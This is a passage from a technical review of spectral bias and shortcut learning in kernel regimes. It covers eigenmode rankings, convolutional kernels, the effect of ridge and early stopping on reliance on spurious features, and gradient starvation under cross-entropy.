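Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted modes with numerically computed ones on three image datasets. They used a Gaussian kernel for CIFAR-5m, which contains more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10; a Laplace kernel for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; and the NTK of a ReLU network for ImageNet-32, which contains shrunken ImageNet photographs. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched the computed ones. They compared the eigenfunctions in groups with similar eigenvalues, since modes with nearly equal eigenvalues mix easily.

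They then combined the formula with Simon and colleagues' theory of learning curves to predict test error without building a kernel matrix. The predictions were accurate for polynomial targets and for real tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals or odd house numbers from even ones. Fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

The tests on SVHN and ImageNet-32 are less direct evidence about ordinary images than the CIFAR-5m test. Karkada and colleagues first partly whitened the images (rescaled the directions towards equal variance) and then scaled every image to unit length. For the NTK, they also gave the biases three times the variance of the weights. The CIFAR-5m test needed no such preparation, but it used a Gaussian kernel rather than an NTK.

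The ansatz fails under three conditions. One is that the coefficients shrink too slowly, so that $c_{\ell+1}\gamma_1$ isn't much smaller than $c_\ell$. Terms of different degree then mix. Karkada and colleagues produced this failure by making a Gaussian kernel too narrow.

The formula can also fail when the variance is concentrated in too few directions. They measure this with the effective dimension, $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, and found that about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel. Low effective dimension is a problem for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK because neither is smooth where two inputs coincide, so expanding them in powers of the inner product works only if all inputs have nearly the same length. High-dimensional data come close to meeting this condition. The Gaussian kernel is smooth, so it still matched the formula when the effective dimension was low.

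The formula also becomes less accurate when the data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement between predicted and actual eigenvalues worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST and was worst for a table of mushroom attributes, although even there the eigenvalues roughly followed the predicted trend. This is a problem for work on shortcuts because two of the four standard datasets are versions of MNIST and many shortcuts take only two values. If $s=\pm1$ indicates whether a patch is present, then $s^2-1$ is always zero, so the quadratic mode that the formula predicts for $s$ doesn't exist. For such datasets, the formula is more reliable for identifying which features rank high than for calculating exact eigenvalues.

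### Activation functions and biases

For a fully connected network, the activation function affects the ranking through the coefficients $c_\ell$. Karkada and colleagues give formulas for a two-layer ReLU network. For unit-length inputs, the ratio $c_2/c_1$ is 0.95 without biases, 0.40 when biases and weights have equal variance, and 0.27 when the biases have three times the variance of the weights. Larger biases therefore strengthen the preference for linear functions over quadratic ones. The coefficient $c_3$ is zero without biases, consistent with the missing odd frequencies on the circle.

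A different activation function can nearly remove the preference for low frequencies. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) analysed a network with $n$ units evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, where only the output weights are trainable. With ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue exceeds the smallest by a factor of order $n^4$. With "Hat" units, whose output is a narrow triangular bump, this factor stays bounded as $n$ grows.

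The difference comes from how much the units overlap. A ReLU unit is active everywhere to one side of its threshold, so many units can contribute to a smooth change in the output, but they must cancel one another almost exactly to produce a rapid oscillation. Hat units overlap only with their neighbours, so they can produce smooth and rapidly oscillating functions about equally easily.

Hong and colleagues also trained all the weights of networks with 8,000 hidden units to fit $\sin x+\sin3x+\sin5x$. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the slow waves first, while the Hat network showed no such order. The Hat network's initial weights were eight times as large as the other networks', so the activation function may not account for the whole difference.

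### Convolutional networks and transformers

A rotation-invariant kernel, such as a fully connected network's, does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave its eigenvalues unchanged. Convolutional networks do depend on the arrangement, because they apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels and then combine the results over larger and larger areas.

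*Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) shows that in infinitely wide networks with inputs of high dimension $d$, a mode's eigenvalue is of order $d^{-(F+S)}$, where $F$ is a frequency index and $S$ a spatial index. If each patch contains $d^a$ pixels, every factor in a polynomial adds $a$ to $F$, so each factor reduces the eigenvalue less when patches are small. The spatial index is the length of the shortest tree of connections that joins the patches involved to the network's output. A connection into a unit that combines $d^b$ inputs has length $b$.

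The table applies this rule to images of $d=256$ pixels, for a fully connected network and two convolutional ones without pooling.

| Function | Fully connected | 16-pixel patches, combined in one step | 4-pixel patches, combined in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | $d^{-1}$ | $d^{-1}$ | $d^{-1}$ |
| Product of two pixels in the same patch | $d^{-2}$ | $d^{-1.5}$ | $d^{-1.25}$ |
| Product of two distant pixels | $d^{-2}$ | $d^{-2}$ | $d^{-2}$ |
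| Degree-four function within a patch | $d^{-4}$ | $d^{-2.5}$ | $d^{-1.75}$ |

In the fully connected network, the product of two neighbouring pixels has an eigenvalue about 256 times smaller than a single pixel's. In the deepest convolutional network, it is only 4 times smaller, and even a degree-four function within a patch has a larger eigenvalue than a product of two distant pixels. These figures are orders of magnitude for the limit of large $d$, so constant factors could change the ranking in a network of realistic size.

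Other analyses of convolutional kernels also find that local functions are easier to learn. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2022) found that these kernels learn spatially localized high-frequency functions more efficiently than fully connected kernels do. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2022) proved that if a target depends on only a few adjacent pixels, the number of those pixels controls how fast the error falls, rather than the size of the whole image.

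Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which averages a filter's responses over different positions. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) showed that, for a kernel with one convolutional layer, pooling multiplies each eigenvalue by a factor that depends on how the mode varies across the image. Without pooling, the factor is one for every mode. Pooling over the whole image keeps the factor at one for modes that weight all positions equally and sets it to zero for all others. With pooling over smaller areas, the top modes vary slowly across positions. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) found that keeping only some of the pooled outputs hardly changes these modes.

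Whether such a preference helps depends on the task. *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (Xiao and Pennington, 2022) compared fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks and found that learning is most efficient when the network's symmetries are compatible with those of the data. But a shortcut can have the same symmetries as the core feature. For example, a pooled network that recognizes birds anywhere can also recognize grass anywhere in the picture.

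A rule can be easy to state and still have a tiny eigenvalue in a transformer, which processes sequences of text units called tokens. Lavie and Ringel studied the task of copying the preceding token, for contexts of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$. If the kernel and the data treat all positions and all tokens alike, symmetry forces about $LV$ functions to have the same eigenvalue. As on the sphere, the sum of these eigenvalues is limited by a fixed total, so each is at most about $1/(LV)$ of that total. With 8,192 positions and 65,536 tokens, that is less than one part in 500 million.

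Real text has no such symmetry, but Lavie and Ringel proved that the resulting limit on learning still applies to it. The number of training sequences must grow at least in proportion to $LV$ times the strength of the ridge penalty. They point out that language models have needed about a billion tokens to learn a related copying mechanism. That figure isn't directly comparable to the limit, which counts sequences rather than tokens and holds only in the kernel regime.

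### Backgrounds, colours and textures

The experiments above measured the eigenvalues of polynomials, not of named features such as "water background", so their implications for shortcuts are inferred. One could check this inference on a particular dataset with Lim and colleagues' availability sum.

The inference is most direct for colour. Suppose a feature shifts each of $n$ pixel values up or down by $a$. The image then moves by $a\sqrt n$, so the feature contributes a variance of $na^2$. A background that changes 6,000 pixel values by 0.1 contributes 60, while a bird that changes 600 values by 0.25 contributes 37.5. The background changes each value less but has the larger variance, so a fully connected network's kernel would favour it if both features were linear. The number of training images that share the feature also matters.

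Colour also tends to have low degree. In Colored-MNIST, a linear function of the pixels, total red minus total blue, separates the two colours. No comparably simple sum separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, so colour probably has both advantages, high variance and low degree. The patch in Patched-MNIST is also a linear feature, but it covers few pixels, so its advantage in variance should be smaller.

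Two textures, such as grass and rippled water, could have the same average colour at every pixel and differ only in how neighbouring pixels vary together. A linear function would then have the same average for both, so separating them requires at least products of pixels, which have small eigenvalues in a fully connected network. Convolution raises the eigenvalues of products of neighbouring pixels, and pooling favours functions that add up such products over the whole image. A bird's outline depends more on relations between distant parts of the image, which gain less from convolution. A convolutional kernel should therefore favour background texture over the bird's shape more strongly than a fully connected kernel does.

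Preprocessing can change these rankings. Fully whitening the images gives every direction the same variance, so the ansatz predicts the same eigenvalue for all linear functions. A colour shortcut would then still benefit from being linear, but no longer from covering many pixels.

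## Does a kernel model trained on squared error keep a shortcut it learned first?

The answer depends on whether the model also finishes learning the modes with small eigenvalues. In the two-feature example, the inputs are the shortcut $3z$ and the core feature $y$. Let $q_1$ be the fraction of the fast mode that the model has learned and $q_2$ the fraction of the slow mode. Adding up the two modes gives

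$$f = 0.77\,(q_1-q_2)\,z + (0.07\,q_1+0.93\,q_2)\,y.$$

The shortcut's weight is proportional to the gap between the fraction of the fast mode the model has learned and the fraction of the slow mode it has learned. The gap is large early in training, when the model has learned most of the fast mode and little of the slow one. If the model fully learns both modes, the shortcut's weight falls to zero. The model keeps part of the shortcut if anything stops it from fully learning the slow mode.

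### When the shortcut disappears

The same argument works for a kernel with any number of modes. With unlimited data and no ridge regularization, the residual decays to zero in every mode with a positive eigenvalue, so the model's output converges to the label regardless of the order in which it learned the modes. If the core feature determines the label, the final output for a duck is the same whether it is in front of a lake or in a forest.

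This requires that the model be able to learn the whole label, meaning that no part of the label lies in modes with an eigenvalue of zero. The training data must also contain some examples on which the two features conflict.

The shortcut must also add no information about the label once the core feature is known. The original Colored-MNIST fails this condition because a quarter of its labels are flipped and the colour is correlated with the label after flipping. If we code the label, colour and digit shape as $\pm1$ and average the colour's accuracy over the two parts of the training data to 85%, the best linear predictor gives colour a weight of 0.60 and digit shape a weight of 0.29. Longer training would not remove the colour's weight, because using colour lowers the training error.

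Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved a case in which the model learns the shortcut first and then mostly loses it. Their inputs form two clusters of equal size, and a linear rule determines the labels. Cluster membership alone is enough to classify 90% of examples correctly, so it is the shortcut. They trained a linear model on squared error, using each example once.

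The variance of the inputs is $v+\Delta$ along the line between the clusters and $\Delta$ in every other direction, so the time constants are $1/(\eta(v+\Delta))$ and $1/(\eta\Delta)$. The experiment used $v=16$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, which gives time constants of about 0.12 and 20. The model first aligned almost perfectly with the direction between the clusters, then turned away from it and aligned almost perfectly with the true rule. The final match is not exact because the label is the sign of a linear function, which a linear output cannot reproduce.

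A proof about the start of training therefore cannot establish what the model uses at the end. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in the kernel regime, the shortcut's margin initially grows faster than the core feature's if the shortcut is strong and reliable enough. The paper concludes that the shortcut's effect will be evident throughout training. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because in the two-feature example the shortcut's weight also grows faster at first but ends at zero.

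The shortcut's disappearance is also specific to this setting. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives preliminary evidence that a feature-learning network with a classification loss can learn the core feature without losing the shortcut. In experiments from *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks kept an early shortcut when trained with stochastic gradient descent but lost it when trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

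### Early stopping and ridge regularization

Suppose we add a ridge term $\tau$ to the covariance matrix of the two inputs. The learned fraction of a mode is then $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ however long training lasts. For the two-feature example, the weights are

$$\text{shortcut: }\frac{7.2\,\tau}{3.24+10\tau+\tau^2},\qquad \text{core: }\frac{3.24+\tau}{3.24+10\tau+\tau^2}.$$

| $\tau$ | Fast mode learned | Slow mode learned | Weight on $z$ | Weight on $y$ | Margin where $z=-y$ |
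|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 91% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.30 | −0.21 |

Above $\tau\approx0.52$, the model misclassifies every example on which the features conflict, even though it has unlimited data and training time and the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The errors come from the penalty on large weights. The core input $y$ is a third as large as the shortcut input, so it needs a weight three times as large to have the same effect on the output.

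Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that, with $\eta=1$, the expected squared error of the estimated weights when training stops at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times the error under a ridge penalty of $\tau=1/t$.

They also showed that stopping at time $t$ gives exactly the same solution as a penalty of strength $\lambda_i/(e^{\lambda_i t}-1)$ on each mode $i$. In the two-feature example at $t=1$, this penalty is 0.84 on the slow mode and 0.0006 on the fast mode, so early stopping is nearly equivalent to a ridge penalty on the slow mode alone.

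The two methods differ more when the regularization is weak. At $t=10$, training has left 3% of the slow mode unlearned, and the shortcut's weight is 0.03. Ridge regression with the corresponding penalty, $\tau=0.1$, leaves 23% unlearned and a shortcut weight of 0.17. The shortcut's weight falls exponentially with training time, but under ridge it falls only in proportion to $\tau$.

With a ridge term, each mode approaches its reduced final level at the faster rate $\lambda_i+\tau$. This leaves less for early stopping to cut off, so the effects of the two methods do not simply add. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that early stopping brings no further benefit once the ridge is large enough.

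### Too few examples

When data is scarce, a model can keep a shortcut even if it fits every training label. If many predictors fit the data, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which often puts weight on both core and shortcut features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a small example without label noise. Using only the core features, the model fits the data by giving one of them a weight of 2. If the shortcut is also available, giving it a weight of 1 lets the model fit the same data with a smaller sum of squared weights.

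Suppose each example in the two-feature problem also contains random noise with a total variance of 50, spread evenly over a million directions. The noise in two different examples is nearly orthogonal, so it adds about 50 to each example's kernel value with itself and almost nothing to the values between examples. The matrix $K(X,X)$ becomes roughly $K(X,X)+50I$, which is the matrix a ridge penalty of $\delta=50$ would give.

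With $P$ examples, the corresponding ridge term on the covariance is $\tau\approx50/P$. The rows of the table for $\tau=0.1$, 0.5 and 1 therefore also describe the average result of training on about 500, 100 and 50 examples with no explicit regularization. With 50 examples, the model fits all its training labels, including the conflicting ones, because it can use the noise in each conflicting example to correct its prediction there. That correction doesn't transfer to new examples, so the model misclassifies most new conflicting examples. The bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues also had perfect training accuracy and low worst-group accuracy, though it may have done so for a different reason.

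More data reduces the problem because the model learns the slow mode more fully. Simon and colleagues showed that each new training example increases a mode's learned fraction $q$ in proportion to $q(1-q)$, so half-learned modes gain the most. At $\tau=0.5$, the slow mode in the example gains about five times as much as the fast one.

### Measuring how much of the shortcut remains

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculated the remaining reliance on the shortcut for linear regression with high-dimensional inputs. Each input consists of a core part $x_c$ and a shortcut part $x_s$, such as a boat and the water behind it. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. The shortcut part is related to the label only through its correlation with the core part.

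To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core part with one from an independently drawn example $\tilde x_c$, and keep the shortcut part and the original label $y$:

$$\mathcal C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_c,x_s),\,y\big).$$

For example, a test image might show a truck in front of the water that originally surrounded a boat. If the output is still correlated with "boat", the background must be responsible. A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal C=0$. In the two-feature example, $\mathcal C$ is 0.8 times the weight on $z$, which gives 0.14, 0.34 and 0.40 for the three positive values of $\tau$ in the table.

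The measure also gives a lower bound on the model's error when core and shortcut parts are drawn independently. If outputs and labels both have mean zero and variance one, the mean squared error on such data is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}$, which is 0.4 for $\mathcal C=0.6$.

However, $\mathcal C$ also depends on the overall size of the output, which makes it a poor guide to classification under a strong ridge. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 in the two-feature example lowers $\mathcal C$ from 0.40 to 0.28, but it also raises the shortcut's weight from 1.7 to 5.4 times the core feature's, so the sign of the output depends more on the shortcut.

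With no ridge penalty and enough examples to determine all the weights, the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error caused by label noise. The true weights on the shortcut part are zero and the error averages to zero over the noise, so $\mathcal C$ is zero on average, which is Bombari and Mondelli's first result. They also proved that $\mathcal C$ is close to zero for nearly every training set when the examples greatly outnumber the inputs. The shortcut's eigenvalues do not affect the average, so even a very easy shortcut disappears on average.

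**With ridge regularization.** Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the full input, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\Pi_s$ the matrix that keeps the shortcut coordinates and sets the core coordinates to zero. Write $\bar\delta=\delta/P$ for the ridge penalty per example. Their Theorem 1 states that $\mathcal C$ is close to

$$\mathcal C^\Sigma=w^{*\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\,\Pi_s\,\Sigma w^*,\qquad 1-\frac{\bar\delta}{\tau}=\frac1P\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\big].$$

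The vector $\Sigma w^*$ contains each input's covariance with the label, and $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma w^*$ contains the weights that ridge regression learns on average. The formula multiplies each shortcut input's learned weight by its covariance with the label and adds up the products.

The equation for $\tau$ combines the ridge penalty with the effect of limited data, and $\tau$ is the same threshold as $\kappa/P$ in the theory of Canatar and colleagues. When there are fewer inputs than examples, $\tau$ is at most $\bar\delta/(1-D/P)$, where $D$ is the number of inputs, so with twice as many examples as inputs, limited data can at most double the effect of the ridge. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are neither very large nor close to zero, and a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs.

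### Correlation and simplicity

Bombari and Mondelli then derived upper bounds on $\mathcal C^\Sigma$ that separate the shortcut's correlation with the core feature from its simplicity. They describe the correlation with the Schur complement,

$$S=\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs},$$

where the subscripts mark the blocks of $\Sigma$ for the core and shortcut parts. For Gaussian data, $S$ is the covariance that the shortcut part still has once the core part is known. In the bird data it would describe how much backgrounds vary among birds of the same kind. If $S$ is small, the background is almost a function of the bird, and few images help the model tell the two apart.

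In the two-feature example, the shortcut input has a variance of 9. The core feature accounts for 5.76 of it, so $S=3.24$. When $\tau$ is small, $\mathcal C$ is about $(5.76/3.24)\,\tau$. Bombari and Mondelli's bound for weak regularization has the same form, with $\tau$ multiplied by

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})-\lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)}$$

and by a factor that depends only on the core part and the scale of the labels. The bound rises with the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})$. They interpret this eigenvalue as simplicity, because a background whose pixels vary together has most of its variance in a few directions.

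The bound doesn't completely separate the effect of the shortcut's size from that of its correlation with the core feature. If $S$ stays fixed while the shortcut's largest eigenvalue grows, the core feature must account for a larger share of the shortcut's variance, so their correlation rises too. Bombari and Mondelli's experiment on synthetic data changed both in this way. To isolate size in the two-feature example, we can reduce the shortcut input from $3z$ to $z$ while keeping its 90% agreement with the label. This has a much larger effect under strong regularization, lowering $\mathcal C$ from 0.40 to 0.19 at $\tau=1$ but only from 0.14 to 0.11 at $\tau=0.1$.

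They also tested the role of simplicity on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, treating the central square of 22 by 22 pixels as the core and the border as the background. Adding random noise to the border reduced the share of its variance in the leading direction. As that share fell, a linear regression relied less on the background. This agrees with the prediction, but the noise also weakened the background's correlation with the label, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop in reliance came from simplicity alone.

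### The best ridge for ordinary test data

Choosing the ridge strength by test loss tends to keep the shortcut if the test data has the same correlations as the training set. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions, the ridge strength with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal C$ is positive and still rises as the ridge strength increases.

A small ridge reduces the error from fitting label noise in proportion to $\tau$, while the error from shrinking the true weights grows only as $\tau^2$. Some ridge therefore always lowers the test loss when there is label noise and more examples than inputs. But $\mathcal C$ also grows in proportion to $\tau$, so the model again relies on the shortcut at the ridge that minimizes test loss.

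The shortcut can lower the test loss when regularization keeps the model from fully fitting the core feature. In the two-feature example at $\tau=1$, removing the shortcut would raise the mean squared error on ordinary test data from 0.18 to 0.25, but would make the model correct on every example where the two features conflict.

The proof that the minimum lies where $\mathcal C$ is rising assumes that the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also requires enough examples per input dimension, and the required number grows as the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ shrinks. Bombari and Mondelli point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have many more images than input dimensions. But raw images have almost no variance in some directions, so they probably don't satisfy the exact condition.

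The experiments still show the same pattern. For Colored-MNIST, Bombari and Mondelli used only the digits 0 and 1, coloured so that colour and digit usually matched. Linear regression hardly relied on colour when the ridge was very weak. As $\bar\delta$ increased, reliance rose until $\bar\delta$ reached about 10, then fell as the whole output shrank. On synthetic Gaussian data, reliance peaked at a $\bar\delta$ of about 1. On both datasets, strengthening the ridge in a range around $\bar\delta = 0.1$ improved the test loss but increased reliance on the shortcut.

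Models can also retain backgrounds that have no correlation with the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, studied regression models that memorize each training image's background together with its label. This effect weakens as the model generalizes better. By contrast, the ridge penalty that gives the best ordinary test loss can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut that is correlated with the label.

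### Reliance without explicit regularization

Linear regression drops the shortcut as the ridge goes to zero, but a two-layer ReLU network did not when Bombari and Mondelli trained one with squared error on Colored-MNIST and on the boats and trucks. The network behaved much like linear regression when the ridge was strong, but it still relied substantially on the shortcut when there was almost no ridge.

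Their explanation uses a random-features model, which is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Since only the output weights change, its kernel is exactly constant. Their Theorem 2 states that, when the model has many more units than training examples, its predictions on new inputs nearly equal those of linear regression with ridge strength

$$\bar\delta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\,\frac{D}{P}+\frac{D}{\mu_1^2\,m}\,\bar\delta.$$

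Here $m$ is the number of units, $\mu_1$ is the size of the linear part of the activation function, and $\tilde\mu^2$ is the total squared size of its higher-degree parts. The first term remains when the explicit ridge $\bar\delta$ is zero.

This extra ridge arises in the same way as the one from random noise in the earlier example. The linear part of the activation contributes the inner product between inputs to the kernel, and the higher-degree parts contribute higher powers of that inner product. In a high-dimensional space, these powers are close to zero for two different inputs but not for an input paired with itself, so they add $\tilde\mu^2$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The model uses the higher-degree functions to fit what the linear part does not fit on each training example, and they have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples.

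The activation function therefore determines how much the trained model still relies on the shortcut. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation gives an effective ridge of about 0.05, and the random-features model relied on the shortcut even with no explicit ridge. An almost linear activation gives an effective ridge of about 0.005, and the model's reliance on the shortcut was close to zero.

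The theorem applies when the input dimension grows in proportion to the number of examples. In that case the random-features model can learn only linear functions of the input. If recognizing the core feature requires a nonlinear function, the model can't learn to predict the label from it, and the shortcut may survive for that reason too. Telling 0s from 1s is unusually easy for a linear function.

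The two-layer network's behaviour could also have causes other than the extra ridge. Bombari and Mondelli trained it for 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 1,000 images. Their default Colored-MNIST training set has 1,000 images, so the network took only 1,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.003. Some slow modes may have needed more time. Both layers were also trained, so the network's kernel may have changed during training, while the random-features model's kernel stays fixed.

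## How does cross-entropy loss change which features are kept?

Researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. Under cross-entropy the modes no longer evolve independently. Depending on the data, the trained model can keep a shortcut that squared error would have removed, or remove one that squared error would have kept.

### How the modes become coupled

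For labels coded as $\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=yf(x)$ is the margin. The strength with which the example pushes its own output towards the correct label is

$$h(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This pull is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so an example that is confidently and correctly classified contributes almost no gradient. Under squared error, the pull at margin $m$ is $1-m$, which falls linearly and turns negative above a margin of one.

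The straight line is what kept the modes separate. Let $f_i$ be the output's coefficient on mode $i$. With unlimited data,

$$\frac{df_i}{dt}=\eta\lambda_i\,\mathbb E\big[\,y\,\phi_i(x)\,h(yf(x))\,\big].$$

For squared error, the average on the right reduces to $c_i-f_i$, which involves only mode $i$. For cross-entropy, $h$ is a nonlinear function of the whole output, so each mode's progress depends on how much all the others have already been learned.

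In the two-feature example, where the inputs are $3z$ and $y$, write the output as $az+by$. The margin is $a+b$ where the features agree and $b-a$ where they conflict. With $\eta=1$ and no ridge,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=9\,[0.9\,h(a+b)-0.1\,h(b-a)],\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=0.9\,h(a+b)+0.1\,h(b-a).$$

In a numerical solution of these equations starting from zero, the shortcut's weight $a$ climbs to about 1.7 and then declines slowly. The model misclassifies every conflicting example until $t\approx9.8$, compared with 1.58 under squared error. The cross-entropy pull starts at 0.5 rather than 1, which accounts for a factor of two in this difference. The rest arises because the pull weakens as the margin grows. At the start, the examples on which the features agree supply 90% of the growth in the core feature's weight $b$. By $t\approx9.8$ their margin is about 2.9, and they supply only about half of a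 much smaller total.

The shortcut's weight approaches $\ln 3\approx1.10$ here rather than returning to zero, while $b$ grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of time. The shortcut therefore becomes negligible relative to $b$, so in this example cross-entropy only delays its removal.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the name gradient starvation to the weakening of one feature's training signal by another that already classifies the examples. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains a feature $x_1$, a fraction $q$ of them also contains a feature $x_2$, and the other class contains neither. Training stops once the network assigns a probability of at least $1-\delta'$ to the correct class on every example of the first class. Under assumptions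 about the initial weights, the probability it then assigns to that class for an input containing only $x_2$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta'}{1-\delta'}\right)^{q}}.$$

If a tenth of the examples contain $x_2$ and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%, even though $x_2$ never occurs in the other class. The frequency of $x_2$ alone would explain this bound, since a loss whose gradient never shrank would also learn $x_2$ only $q$ times as fast as $x_1$. Starvation lowers the probability further, because the examples that contain $x_2$ also contain $x_1$, so their gradients shrink soonest.

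They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in photographs. A network trained on these images classified new images with the same alteration perfectly, but got only 43.2% of unaltered photographs right. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because brightness predicted the label perfectly. No training example penalized its use, so a model trained on squared error could have failed in the same way.

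Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, put the idea in terms of the NTK. Stack the gradients $g(x_i)$ of the training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, multiply each row by its label, and take the singular value decomposition

$$Y\Phi=USV^\top,$$

where $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels. They call the columns of $V$ features. These are directions in weight space, and the squared singular values $s_j^2$ are the eigenvalues of $K(X,X)$, so their features correspond to modes on the training set. Column $j$ of $U$ says how mode $j$ contributes to the margin of each example. If $m$ is the list of all the margins, the network's response to mode $j$ is $\zeta_j=(U^\top m)_j$.

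They add a small ridge penalty so that training has a finite end point, and write $\zeta_j^*$ for the response there. Mode $i$ starves mode $j$ if strengthening mode $i$ lowers the final response to mode $j$. Their theorem says that this happens for two weakly coupled modes with $s_1^2>s_2^2$:

$$\frac{d\zeta_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0.$$

A short calculation shows where cross-entropy enters. Take two examples and suppose that mode 1 belongs almost entirely to example 1 but also adds a small amount $\epsilon$ to the margin of example 2. To first order, the columns of $U$ are $(1,\epsilon)$ and $(-\epsilon,1)$, so $\zeta_2=m_2-\epsilon m_1$. At the end of training with a ridge of strength $\delta$, the margins satisfy

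$$\delta\,m_i=\sum_j y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)\,h(m_j).$$

Differentiating this condition gives, again to first order in $\epsilon$,

$$\frac{d\zeta_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}=-\epsilon\,\frac{dm_1}{d(s_1^2)}\cdot\frac{s_2^2\,\big(|h'(m_2)|-|h'(m_1)|\big)}{\delta+s_2^2\,|h'(m_2)|}.$$

For squared error, $h$ has the same slope everywhere, so the right-hand side is zero and the modes stay independent. For cross-entropy, $h$ gets flatter as the margin grows. Example 1 has the larger margin, so the expression is negative. Mode 1 has made the network's prediction on example 2 somewhat more confident, so that example now contributes less to learning mode 2.

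The theorem assumes a linearized network, two classes, a small ridge and a matrix $U$ close to the identity, so that each mode belongs mainly to one example or one separate block of examples. It also assumes that $\epsilon$ is positive, meaning that a training step on either example helps the other. If the two examples conflict, $\epsilon$ is negative and the sign reverses, at least to this order. The theorem is therefore a better description of examples on which the shortcut and core features agree than of examples on which they disagree. It doesn't establish whether the weaker mode carries the core feature.

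Pezeshki and colleagues found the same kind of effect in an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. They trained it on two interlocking crescents of points, which a curved boundary separates well. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

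### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs:

$$\sum_i\left[\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\frac{\beta}{2}f(x_i)^2\right].$$

Suppose that $K(X,X)$ is invertible, so that the weights can set each training output separately. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every output must then be zero, which gives

$$h(m_i)=\beta\,m_i.$$

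Every training example ends with the same margin, about 1.63 for $\beta=0.1$, regardless of the eigenvalues or the other examples. Strengthening one mode no longer changes the final response to another.

The trained model's outputs on the training examples are the labels multiplied by 1.63. Gradient descent from zero output finds the smallest change in the weights that achieves these outputs, so in the kernel regime the trained model is 1.63 times the kernel regression solution. This factor doesn't change the sign of any output, so spectral decoupling gives exactly the same classifications as fully trained squared error without a ridge, for any value of $\beta$.

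Under cross-entropy, the outputs still move according to $K(X,X)$, so modes with large eigenvalues are still learned first. Pezeshki and colleagues derived their decoupled equations for auxiliary variables, one per example, and noted that these variables must reach the same end point as gradient descent but need not follow the same path.

The main experiments on spectral decoupling used ordinary networks outside the kernel regime. On the original Colored-MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are flipped, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. Invariant risk minimization reached 67.1%, but it needs the training data divided into parts with different colour correlations, whereas spectral decoupling used the pooled data.

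The penalized network had still learned colour. On images with the digit removed and only the reversed colour left, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network, but much less confident. The digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when both were present.

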